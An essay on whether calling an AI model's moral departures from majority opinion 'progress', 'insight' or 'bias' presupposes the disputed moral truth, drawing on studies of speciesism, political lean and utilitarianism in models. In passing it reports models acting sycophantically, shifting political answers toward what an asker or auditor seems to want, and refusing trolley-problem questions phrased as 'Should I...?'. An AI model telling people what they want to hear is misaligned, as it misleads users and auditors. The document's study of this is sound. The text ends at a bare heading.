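# Does calling an AI model's moral departure from majority opinion progress assume the moral truth in dispute?

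## What the words progress, insight and bias claim about a model's moral view

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, end a pregnancy or lie to a dying relative. The answers often include a verdict, which sometimes differs from what most people think. Some observers call such a difference moral progress, or credit the model with an insight that the public lacks. Others attribute it to bias. People can easily choose "progress" or "insight" when they like the direction of the difference and "bias" when they don't.

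A departure here is a difference between a model's moral verdict and the verdict of most people in some named population. A model's "view" means only the verdict it regularly produces, whether or not the model believes anything.

### How a model comes to state a moral verdict

Developers train a model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text that is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another. In post-training, developers adjust the model using example answers, ratings of its answers or written principles until it behaves like an assistant.

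Both stages affect the verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) took the five kinds of moral concern that moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology, distinguishes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and looked for them in the numbers that models compute on the way to an answer. All five turned up as separate patterns after pretraining alone. Post-training then altered the patterns selectively, in ways that varied from one family of models to another, but it did not create them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, drew moral judgments out of models that had gone through pretraining only. Their algorithm searches for labels that cohere with one another and needs no human labels to learn from, and on two benchmarks, Norm Bank and ETHICS, it beat both the plain pretrained models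 and the chatbots. (To beat them is to match more of the answers that the benchmarks treat as correct.)

Developers can also train a particular moral view into a model on purpose and then lose it by accident. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that acquired compassion for animals in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Later training for general helpfulness eroded it. The paper attributes this to interference between the two kinds of training inside the model, and suggests that any narrowly held value would fade in the same way unless post-training reinforced it. The mechanism is not specific to animals. A view is inherited if a model states it because its training text contained it or its later training rewarded it. A developer could probably produce inherited views about animals, embryos or gambling in much the same way.

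### A departure from whom?

Whether a model's moral view departs from majority opinion depends on the population it is compared with. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 12,000 American adults in spring 2025, 96 per cent regarded eating meat as morally acceptable or not a moral issue, while about 47 per cent called abortion morally wrong and roughly half did not (*Survey finds Americans divided on moral issues*, 2026). A model that condemns eating meat therefore disagrees with nearly all American adults, while one that condemns abortion agrees with close to half of them.

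Whether a model's moral view departs from majority opinion also depends on the country. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally* (2026) reports that half or more of adults in the Latin American and African countries surveyed call abortion morally unacceptable, while in most of the European countries the vast majority find it acceptable or see no moral issue in it. A model that calls abortion morally unacceptable therefore departs from majority opinion in much of Europe but conforms to it in much of Latin America.

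The real figures for meat and abortion are far apart, so an invented case is easier to think about. Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of the public accept both eating meat and early abortion. Model A's verdict is that raising animals for meat is wrong because animals count morally, and Model B's is that early abortion is wrong because the embryo counts morally. The case is designed so that each model departs from a majority of the same size in the same public.

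Both views are also expansive: they give moral weight to more kinds of beings than the majority does. Yet people usually call A's view progressive and B's conservative. This may be partly because B's verdict conflicts with a liberal view, one that favours individual freedom and equal status over tradition, authority or group loyalty. But A's verdict also takes a freedom away from farmers and people who eat bacon. Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, describes the general difficulty: people can often expand one value only by contracting another, as sexual liberty grew at the expense of sexual purity, and they can't tell which direction is progress without ranking the two.

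### Progress and insight as success words

The word "progress" does not always express approval, since a disease can also progress. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) distinguishes five senses of the word, ranging from the mere succession of events to improvement, and concludes that adding "moral" selects the sense of improvement. She describes moral progress as a success concept that people use to mark accomplishments and corrections. A person cannot sincerely call a change moral progress and also say that it made things morally worse.

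Philosophers disagree about what else the term requires. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, divide the proposals into broad and narrow conceptions. A broad conception counts any morally desirable change as progress. A narrow conception adds a condition. In the best-known version, from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, the change must come about through the exercise or improvement of human moral powers. By that standard, it is doubtful that a verdict a model acquired in training could be moral progress by itself, even if the verdict were correct. Both kinds of conception require the change to be for the better.

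In *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, Charlie Blunden points out that moral progress means only that things are better than they were, and they may still be bad. He splits any claim of progress into two questions: what the normative criteria are, and whether some development met them. Surveys and experiments on language models can help answer the second question, but they cannot supply the criteria.

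The word "progress" also fits a model awkwardly, because progress is a change over time, while model A and the public differ at a single moment. Calling A's verdict progress treats the public's view as a stage that the model has already passed. That could mean that the public will adopt A's view, which is a prediction, or that it ought to, which is a moral judgment. Only the moral judgment justifies the praise, since publics have adopted terrible ideas before.

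Calling a view an "insight" implies that it is true, much as calling a change "progress" implies that it is an improvement. It also implies that the view was not reached by luck. If raising animals for meat is permissible, model A's view is mistaken and so is not an insight. An observer who credits A with insight but denies it to B because they think B is mistaken has therefore taken two moral positions, one about animals and one about embryos.

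### Bias needs a standard

To call a verdict biased is to say that it deviates from some baseline, and what the word means depends on which baseline is used. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used moral foundations theory to elicit value judgments from a wide range of models and measured their bias relative to a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from the human baseline and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Bias in this sense is a distance from what people believe and doesn't imply error. In the invented case, A and B are both biased because both reject what 70 per cent accept, but either could still be right.

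In ordinary speech, "bias" usually means more than distance from a population's views. It means that something has pulled a judgment away from the truth, or from what good reasoning would have delivered (some philosophers define bias in general as a systematic departure from a norm). In this sense it is the opposite of "insight", and nobody can apply it to a moral verdict without some idea of the right verdict or the right way to reach one. A writer who measures a model's distance from a population and then treats that distance as error must also assume that the population is right.

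*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), which compares ChatGPT's views on political economy with people's, rejects that premise: "following the majority does not ensure morality or truth." It recommends distinguishing responses that reflect an ideology from those that rest on equity and fairness, and it holds that regulators should not label a model's bias ideological if it stems from shared values of social justice. But this proposal has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which values count as fairness and which as ideology. A defender of model B would say that protecting the embryo is a matter of fairness to a being that cannot speak for itself, and a regulator who labeled that answer ideological would be disagreeing with the defender about ethics.

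### Three ways to presuppose a moral view

The complaint that such labels "presuppose" the disputed moral truth can mean three quite different things.

The claim that "progress" assumes the moral truth in dispute can be a point about the word's meaning. "Progress" contains the idea of improvement, so anyone who calls a model's departure from majority opinion progress is saying that the model's view is better. This presupposition is unavoidable and fairly harmless. "Cure" contains the idea of health, yet doctors can still find out whether a drug cures a disease. The fact that a conclusion makes a moral claim does not show that the argument for it assumed that claim from the start.

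The charge that "progress" assumes the moral truth in dispute can mean that a prior moral belief decides what the evidence supports. Suppose someone supports model A by citing the abolition of slavery, which was plainly an improvement and widened the circle of those who count morally. A's verdict widens the circle again, to include animals. This supports A only for a person who already thinks that animals are like enslaved people in the respect that mattered, and a person who thinks the same of embryos can use the identical argument for B. Readers of the blog Cold Takes raised a related objection to talk of progress in general, that it judges the past by today's standards and so favors the present. Sauer and colleagues report a similar complaint that philosophers take the status quo for granted when they begin from examples they assume most people will accept.

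The charge that an argument presupposes the disputed view can also be a point about persuasion. An argument presupposes the view dialectically when it uses a premise that the opponent rejects, and so cannot persuade him. Whether it does so depends on the audience. The Blog of the APA cites a 2020 Pew study in which 94 per cent of Swedish respondents and 7 per cent of Nigerian respondents said that society should accept homosexuality. An argument that starts from growing acceptance of gay people as an obvious case of progress would be well received in Sweden but would fail to persuade most listeners in Nigeria.

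The evidential and dialectical senses can each apply without the other. An argument can have true and well-supported premises and still fail to persuade a stubborn opponent, and two people who share a prejudice can persuade each other with no evidence at all. Calling A's departure progress always assumes the truth in dispute in the conceptual sense, because it asserts one side of the dispute. Whether it does so in the evidential sense depends on what the observer offers in support, and in the dialectical sense on who is listening. Whether any of this is a fault is a separate question, since every argument has premises that someone could reject.

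### What progress means to a realist and to an anti-realist

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Anti-realism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that there is no consensus on what realism is, and cites the philosopher Crispin Wright's remark that someone who declares herself a realist has probably said very little by doing so.

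For a realist, model A's verdict is progress if it is nearer the moral truth than the public's verdict, whether or not anyone ever comes to agree. Anti-realists need another account of "better", and Albersmeier discusses two that give different results here. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that a moral claim is true relative to the emotional dispositions of those who judge. He argues that people will always rank their current values above the ones they gave up, for the trivial reason that they now hold them. On this account, a vegetarian who calls A's verdict progress is saying little more than that he shares it. Prinz does allow comparisons by qualities that are not themselves moral, such as consistency, stability and fit with the facts. A and B could both be judged by these qualities, and the result isn't settled in advance.

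Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, treats morality as a human invention for repairing failures of altruism within a group. Progress then means that the rules do this job better, and moral truth is whatever survives as they improve. Buchanan and Powell object that if morality's job is fixed in this way, moral concern about animals has no natural place in it. If they are right, Kitcher's account has difficulty counting A's verdict as progress, although it is the verdict of the two that people usually call progressive.

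A stricter sceptic, who thinks that all moral claims are false, has to give up "progress" and "insight", and can use "bias" only to mean distance from a population average. For everyone else, the dispute over realism matters less than it might seem. Buchanan and Powell argue that judging abolition to be progress is no more problematic than judging slavery to be wrong. Realists and anti-realists disagree about what it is for something to be better, but an anti-realist who calls A's verdict progress still takes a side in the dispute about meat.

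### What would make a test neutral

A direction-neutral test could avoid assuming the moral truth in dispute. People can state and apply such a test without saying which disputed moral view is correct, and it could favour either side. The rule "a model errs whenever it disagrees with most people" meets the first condition, since it mentions no disputed issue such as animals or embryos, but fails the second because it always favours the majority. A coin toss meets both conditions but gives no evidence about which view is right, so a useful test also needs some reason to think that views that pass it are more often right than views that fail.

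That reason is likely to bring in a moral assumption, so a test worded neutrally may still rest on one. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines an example from Kitcher, who proposes that a change counts as progress if it comes out of a conversation in which everyone potentially affected takes part, all are well informed, and all regard one another with sympathy and as equals. The wording is neutral on meat and abortion, but anyone who applies it to models A and B must first decide whether a hen or an embryo is one of the affected individuals, which is most of what the two sides are arguing about. Kitcher also bases his account of the right conversation on admired cases, including the abolitionist, feminist and LGBT+ movements. Someone who doubts that one of these was an improvement has no reason to accept a procedure modelled on it.

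Claims about causes can hide assumptions in the same way. In *Questioning origins*, Hufendiek (2025) finds what she calls mixed claims in research on the evolution of morality. These combine a hypothesis about causal history with ethical or metaethical assumptions about which abilities or norms make people moral. Suppose someone trusts model A's verdict over model B's because A's came from reasoning about suffering and B's came from religious texts. That person is making a causal claim about the models' training, but is also assuming that reasoning about suffering is a good guide to what is wrong and that religious texts are a poor one. Hufendiek advises researchers in her field to make such assumptions explicit, which in this case would at least show a religious believer what he disagrees with.

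## How studies label departures in each direction

Researchers have called language models biased both for agreeing with the public and for disagreeing with it. Most of the studies that fault a model for agreeing are about animals.

### Agreement with the majority as bias

Speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species membership. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) criticized language models for repeating stereotypes and euphemisms about animals from their training text. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reported that Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments, and several of OpenAI's GPT models do not reject speciesist practices, and inferred that the models have a speciesist bias. Most people don't reject practices such as eating meat either, so the paper is faulting the models for not departing from majority opinion.

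Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, asked seventeen models to judge whether each of 1,003 short first-person statements was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. In these statements someone loves a pigskin jacket, for instance, or enjoys shooting pheasants. On average, the models classified 86 per cent as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. The scoring treats every statement as wrong, so a model loses a mark if it finds nothing wrong with loving a pigskin jacket. The researchers conclude that the models recognise speciesism well enough and that the problem lies in how they evaluate it. A meat-eater could reply that the models understand the word and just don't share the researchers' disapproval.

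This part of the study has no human sample, so it doesn't show how far the models agree with the public. The models condemned 28 per cent of the statements about meat and 49 per cent of those about fur, which roughly follows Western custom. But nearly all the Americans in the Pew survey had no moral objection to eating meat. The figures are only loosely comparable, because one survey gives a share of people and the other a share of statements, some of which are callous (in one, a person who likes goose liver doesn't care how it is made). Still, the models may well be more sympathetic to animals than the public is, and the benchmark would mark them down anyway.

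The same researchers also compared seven models with people. On the Speciesism Scale, where scores run from 1 to 7 and higher scores mean stronger speciesist attitudes, 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. In dilemmas about two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human over any number of dogs or pigs up to a hundred. Adults showed a weaker preference for humans, and children a much weaker one. So the models departed from people in both directions. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the low scale scores may reflect "slightly more progressive" views, and they call the boat results a stronger bias than people have.

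These labels are consistent because they all follow from the principle that species membership alone does not justify worse treatment. By that principle, most of the public is biased too. The researchers allow that someone might save the human for other reasons, such as a longer life ahead. They also write that reducing speciesism in models is desirable if speciesism is unjustifiable, or if society at least undervalues farmed animals, but they use the word "bias" without that condition.

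In another set of dilemmas, there was medicine for only one of two patients. Five of the seven models chose a chimpanzee with high cognitive capacity over a human with low cognitive capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively read the models' answers to these dilemmas as less speciesist than people's. A campaigner for people with intellectual disabilities would probably describe choosing the chimpanzee in much harsher terms.

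Other animal benchmarks build the assumption into their scoring. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses test items that pair a prompt with two possible answers. The "aligned" answer endorses a pro-animal conclusion. The "misaligned" answer acknowledges the concern but accepts a trade-off, leaves the matter to individual choice or defers to the status quo. The two answers share most of their vocabulary, which is good design because it separates a model's stance from its familiarity with words about animal welfare. But "aligned" usually means a model behaves as people want it to, and here most people's view may count as misaligned. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes MANTA, a test that puts a model through three rounds of scripted pressure and scores whether the model keeps its stance on animal welfare, though people might call a model dogmatic if it defended embryos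 as stubbornly.

### Equal lives as the standard

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. For each country, it fits a curve to the model's choices in which value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each doubling adds the same amount. It then calculates the exchange rate from the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal value. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. *Utility Engineering* calls these results "morally concerning biases".

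The standard here is that lives count equally whatever the country. Few readers will dispute it, but it is a moral principle, not a finding about public opinion. Someone who thinks an American company's model should put Americans first would also call the result biased, for a different reason. The same method can compare animal species. A model that trades one human for many pigs also has an unequal exchange rate, but most people would be alarmed if the rate were equal, so the calculation alone can't show which inequalities to worry about.

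### Distance from people as bias

Research on political lean usually takes voters or parties as its reference point. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard sets of political questions. On 1,540 items from Pew surveys, each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57 to 63 per cent of the time. Studies of this kind call such a lean "political bias", but a model can match majority opinion and still register as left-leaning on questions where most Americans side with the Democrats.

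Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the lean depends on who is asking. When they reran the 500 most partisan items with an opening line in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. An asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat moved the models much less. On a smaller set of items, models told to guess what an unidentified asker wanted to hear picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Some of the ideology that auditors have reported in models may therefore reflect the models' guesses about what auditors want to hear.

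The label a study gives also depends on its reference point. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) finds a "consistent left-leaning bias" by measuring from the centre of the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose midpoint is not any country's average opinion. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with real votes in parliaments and finds them left-leaning or centrist. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used two Swiss sources. On a voter questionnaire, the further right a party stood, the less the models agreed with it. On actual referendum questions, they agreed most with two centrist parties, and two of the models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike. The same models would therefore have been labelled left-wing in an audit that used only the questionnaire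 and cautious in one that used only the referendums.

Calling a model's left lean a moral mistake on this evidence assumes that the right position is somewhere between the parties. That middle ground moves whenever a party changes its platform, and it's hard to see why the moral truth would move with it.

Comparisons of verdicts in moral dilemmas also tend to use people as the standard. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. The models were substantially more utilitarian than human subjects, meaning that they put more weight on the number of lives saved. Engel and colleagues treat the human answers as ground truth, call the mismatch misalignment, and warn of "utilitarian bias".

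Engel and colleagues base their argument on who has the authority to decide. A judge must apply the choices of democratic lawmakers, not moral convictions that a model picked up in training. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that the human subjects were right, and experimental subjects don't have a legislature's authority. Engel and colleagues also note that the law need not mirror popular opinion. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to protect people in a building, while some common-law jurisdictions openly weigh lives against one another in cases of necessity. Whether a utilitarian answer is legally acceptable could therefore depend on the jurisdiction.

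The wording of a dilemma can also create or remove a departure. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer. A label can also describe a direction without judging it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of groups of models that deliberate, does this in its title, which doesn't call the direction bias or insight.

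*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that can count against a model even when it agrees with the majority. The study took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct, and ran each of ten models on each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. It measured the difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that found the conduct acceptable. If 55 per cent of people approve and the model approves every time, the model has sided with the majority, but the gap is 45 percentage points. The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people. Treating these differences as defects assumes that a good moral adviser should reflect the range of opinion, but someone facing a dilemma that divides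 people may prefer an adviser who picks a side and gives reasons.

### Liberal departures as error

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology that displaces the commitment to truth, and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI.

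The order's three examples differ in kind. One image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, a factual error that a historian can show without any view on DEI. Another model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, which is a fault if the races deserve equal treatment. The third example is a model's claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order presents this moral judgment as a failure of accuracy. Nearly everyone would reject the judgment, but no historical record or measurement shows it to be false.

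The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This wording could also apply to conservative judgments, but the only dogma the order names is DEI.

Officials have since turned the principles into contract terms. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructed agencies to apply them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on the Defense Department's own guidance in October 2026. Someone at the department will have to decide which outputs are ideological. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output.

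The critics have some evidence that models lean left. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, reports on a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave the right-leaning side alone. These figures don't show whether the left-leaning arguments were wrong, and giving both sides is neutral only if both deserve a hearing.

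Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration treats a properly built model as a source of neutral truth, and so recasts attempts to reduce discrimination as ideological interference. Her evidence includes a hospital algorithm that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Calling that bias also relies on a moral standard, that equally sick patients should get equal care, though hardly anyone would reject it.

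### One structure, several standards

Researchers who write of speciesist bias and officials who write of woke bias both make a moral assumption when they choose a standard to compare a model's answers with. They then label the difference according to that standard.

| Source | Result | Standard | Direction | Label | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jotautaitė and colleagues, benchmark | 17 models condemn 34% of 1,003 statements | Condemning all of them | Toward accepted uses of animals | "Speciesist bias" | Species alone does not justify worse treatment |
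| Jotautaitė and colleagues, Speciesism Scale | Models score 1.8–3.3, people about 3.6 | A sample of Americans | More concern for animals | "Slightly more progressive" | The same |
| *Utility Engineering* | GPT-4o values US lives below Chinese, and Chinese below Pakistani | Equal value of lives | Away from equality | "Morally concerning biases" | Nationality does not affect a life's worth |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Six models closer to Democrats on 57–63% of 1,540 items | Answers of Democrats and Republicans | Liberal | "Political bias" | If bias is a fault, a model should stand between the parties |
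| Engel and colleagues | GPT models more utilitarian than people across 41 dilemmas | Human subjects' answers | Utilitarian | "Misalignment" | Legal advice should follow the public or its lawmakers |
| Russo and colleagues | Top ten values make up 81.6% of models' mentions, 35.2% of people's | The spread of human judgments | Toward a few common values | "Pluralistic moral gap" | Advice should reflect the range of opinion |
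| Executive Order 14319 | Three examples of outputs | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Liberal | "Ideological biases" | DEI distorts the truth and is not a defensible moral view |

Labels with the same structure can differ in how defensible they are. The case against speciesism may be much stronger or much weaker than the case against DEI, but showing either requires an argument about animals or race, which the word "bias" doesn't provide.

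Nobody seems to have measured how often observers praise a departure in one direction and fault an equal departure in the other. The examples show that this happens but not how common it is, and people who study speciesism in models probably already cared about animals. A researcher could measure it by giving reviewers two versions of the same results, one with the direction reversed, and recording which words they choose for each.

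### Most evaluations need an answer key

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, has the closest thing to a census, a survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. It classifies the papers by the cases, behaviour and metrics involved, not by the direction of departures. Of the 69 papers, 52 (75 per cent) compare a model's judgments with a reference standard. Machine learning researchers call such a standard "ground truth", meaning the answers that count as correct for scoring. Some papers took theirs from crowd workers and others from experts. Only 10 papers (15 per cent) examined whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a particular answer.

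If the answer key came from majority opinion, model A would lose marks on meat and model B on abortion. Model A would gain marks, and the majority would lose them, if opponents of speciesism wrote the key.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that moral ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so an answer key has to combine their judgments. Different methods of combining them give different keys, and the resulting key may be incoherent. Suppose three people consider whether every being that can suffer counts morally, and whether hens can suffer. Ann accepts both claims and concludes that hens count. Ben accepts only the claim about suffering beings, and Cara only the claim about hens, so both deny that hens count. A majority accepts each premise but a majority rejects the conclusion, so a model that matched the majority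 on all three would get full marks while contradicting itself.

They propose asking instead whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should justify them adequately and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones. Someone still has to set the range, and a person who thinks condemning meat is absurd will set it differently from a vegetarian. But this assumes less than an answer key does, because setting a range that includes both A and B doesn't require deciding which is right.

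### The fetus and the animal

In these studies, "progressive" covers both expansive and liberal views, though a view can be one without the other. The Speciesism Scale includes the claim that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, which is expansive and arguably liberal. The claim that Pakistani and American lives count equally is liberal but not expansive, since everyone concerned is human. Model B's verdict on abortion is expansive but not liberal. A utilitarian answer to the trolley problem is neither, because it gives weight to the same people and only adds them up differently.

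Moral foundations theory doesn't group the two directions together. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the theory classes care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones. The individualizing concerns are close to what people mean by liberal morality. But a defender of the embryo can appeal to care for a vulnerable being, as a defender of the hen does, without mentioning sanctity.

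The design of the speciesism benchmark would work equally well for embryos. Opponents of abortion could write a thousand statements by people comfortable with ending early pregnancies, define them all as discrimination by stage of development, and ask models which ones are wrong. If the models recognised most statements as fitting the definition but condemned few, the paper could report "developmental bias" and recommend retraining. Supporters of abortion rights would object that the benchmark assumed its conclusion. A political audit could score the same tolerant answers as closer to Democrats' views and report a left-wing bias.

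## What the direction of a departure can and cannot show

Someone who credits model A with insight and dismisses model B as biased could argue that the direction of a departure is evidence of how the model works. Good reasoners reach true conclusions more often than false ones. So if animals count morally and early embryos don't, A's verdict is some evidence that A reasoned its way there, and B's is some evidence that B only repeated its training.

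People form opinions about whether a model reasoned. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of how AI answers affect people's moral decisions, one participant in the "AI reasoning" group said afterwards that the AI had given arguments about moral norms. Another thought it was "a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people to save, or that it had perhaps followed an instruction. Probability theory can show how far the verdict alone could justify such an opinion.

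### Bayes' rule and three quantities

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain it with a new pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women and counts how often it is positive for those who are pregnant and for those who aren't. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the test is positive for 90 per cent of pregnant women and 10 per cent of the rest, the ratio is 9. A woman who thinks she is as likely to be pregnant as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. After a positive result, she multiplies those odds by 9 to get 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A ratio of 1 would have left her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered them.

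For a language model, the evidence is that it stated a departing view, and the two hypotheses are that it reasoned and that it repeated its training. The ratio depends on three quantities:

- q is the probability, in the observer's opinion before hearing the model, that the departing view is correct.
- r is the reliability of a model that reasons, meaning the probability that it reaches the correct answer.
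- b is the probability that a model merely repeating its training would state the view, whether or not the view is true.

Assume that the question has only two answers, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". A reasoning model can then arrive at the departing view in two ways. Either the view is correct and the model gets it right, which has probability qr, or the view is mistaken and the model gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). Adding these and dividing by b gives the likelihood ratio for reasoning over repetition:

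[qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)] / b

As an illustration, suppose r is 0.8, b is 0.5, and the observer starts with even odds on whether the model reasoned. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

| q | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model reasoned | Probability that it reasoned and is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

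The last column is close to what people mean by insight, and it ranges from 58 per cent down to 11 per cent for the same output. A vegetarian who supports abortion rights might put q at 0.9 for model A's verdict on meat and at 0.1 for model B's verdict on abortion. A meat-eater who opposes abortion might do the reverse. Even if they agree about r and b and calculate correctly, each will credit a different model with insight and suspect the other model of parroting, only because they already had different views about animals and embryos.

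The top of the fraction can be written as ½ + 2(q − ½)(r − ½). If the observer has no opinion on the disputed question, or thinks a reasoning model is as likely to get it wrong as right, one of the brackets is zero and the direction of the verdict makes no difference. So the defence of the person who praises A and faults B works only for someone who already leans one way on the moral question and also thinks moral reasoning tends to find the right answer (or tends to miss it).

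### Where neutral evidence can enter

An observer with no opinion about meat sets q at 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5/b whatever the value of r. If a model repeating its training would condemn eating meat 20 per cent of the time, b is 0.2, the ratio is 2.5, and the probability that A reasoned rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The observer can reach this conclusion without deciding whether A is right. Researchers can investigate b by studying what a model learned from, and their findings could favour A or B, depending on which view was rarer in training.

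The view's significance depends on how unusual it is for a model with that training, which may differ from how unusual it is among the public. Nearly all Americans accept eating meat, but most of them probably never write about its ethics, while animal advocates write about it a great deal.

If b is low enough, the verdict should make even committed opponents of a view think it more likely that A reasoned. With r at 0.8, the top of the fraction can't fall below 0.2, which is its value for someone certain that the view is false. So the verdict favours reasoning for every observer if b is under 0.2, and repetition for every observer if b is over 0.8. Suppose b is 0.1 and a meat-eater has q at 0.1. The ratio is 2.6, so he should think it 72 per cent likely that A reasoned. He should also think it 75 per cent likely that A is wrong. That combination isn't odd, because people often meet careful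 arguments for conclusions they reject.

Neutral evidence about b therefore can't show by itself that a view is correct. When the undecided observer, with q at 0.5 and b at 0.2, hears A's verdict, his confidence that eating meat is wrong rises to 0.71, but only because r was 0.8. With r at 0.5, it stays at 0.50. With r at 0.2, it falls to 0.29, because the conclusion of a reasoner that usually gets moral questions wrong is evidence for the opposite view. The probability that A reasoned is 0.71 in all three cases, and it matches the observer's confidence in the first case only by coincidence.

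The moral assumption is now in r instead of q. A philosopher who thinks that careful argument usually improves people's ethics will put r well above 0.5, while a traditionalist who thinks that clever argument talks people out of hard-won moral wisdom might put it below 0.5. They disagree about ethics even though neither has mentioned animals or embryos, and settling their disagreement would take something like a track record of right and wrong moral answers.

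Observers can also reintroduce q through their choice of r. Suppose someone sets r at 0.8 for questions about animals and 0.4 for questions about embryos. There could be a good reason for the difference, but if he can't say why reasoning should work so much better on one topic, he has probably let his opinion of the answers determine the values.

### Views that a model neither inherited nor reasoned to

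The calculation covers only reasoning and repetition, but a model may state a view for other reasons. Its answers may vary at random from one run to the next. Training it for one purpose may have changed its verdicts on something unrelated. Or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. In that case, training may have rewarded agreeableness without ever rewarding this particular view. Something like sycophancy probably explains why models gave Törnberg and Schimmel more Republican answers when the asker claimed to be a Republican.

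Such a third explanation can prevent good evidence against repetition from supporting reasoning. Suppose the undecided observer gives reasoning, repetition and sycophancy a third of the probability each, and keeps b at 0.2. The user who asked A about meat had mentioned being vegan, so a sycophantic model would have condemned meat 90 per cent of the time. A's answer is still 2.5 times as likely under reasoning as under repetition. But the probability of reasoning falls from 0.33 to 0.31, while the probability of sycophancy rises to 0.56. An observer who had considered only reasoning and repetition would have been fairly confident that A reasoned.

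A model's conclusion can also come from both repetition and reasoning. The model might take the premise that suffering is bad from its training text and reason from there to a conclusion about meat that the text seldom states. The three quantities can't represent this case without more detail about which steps came from the text.

### Plausible claims and trusted sources

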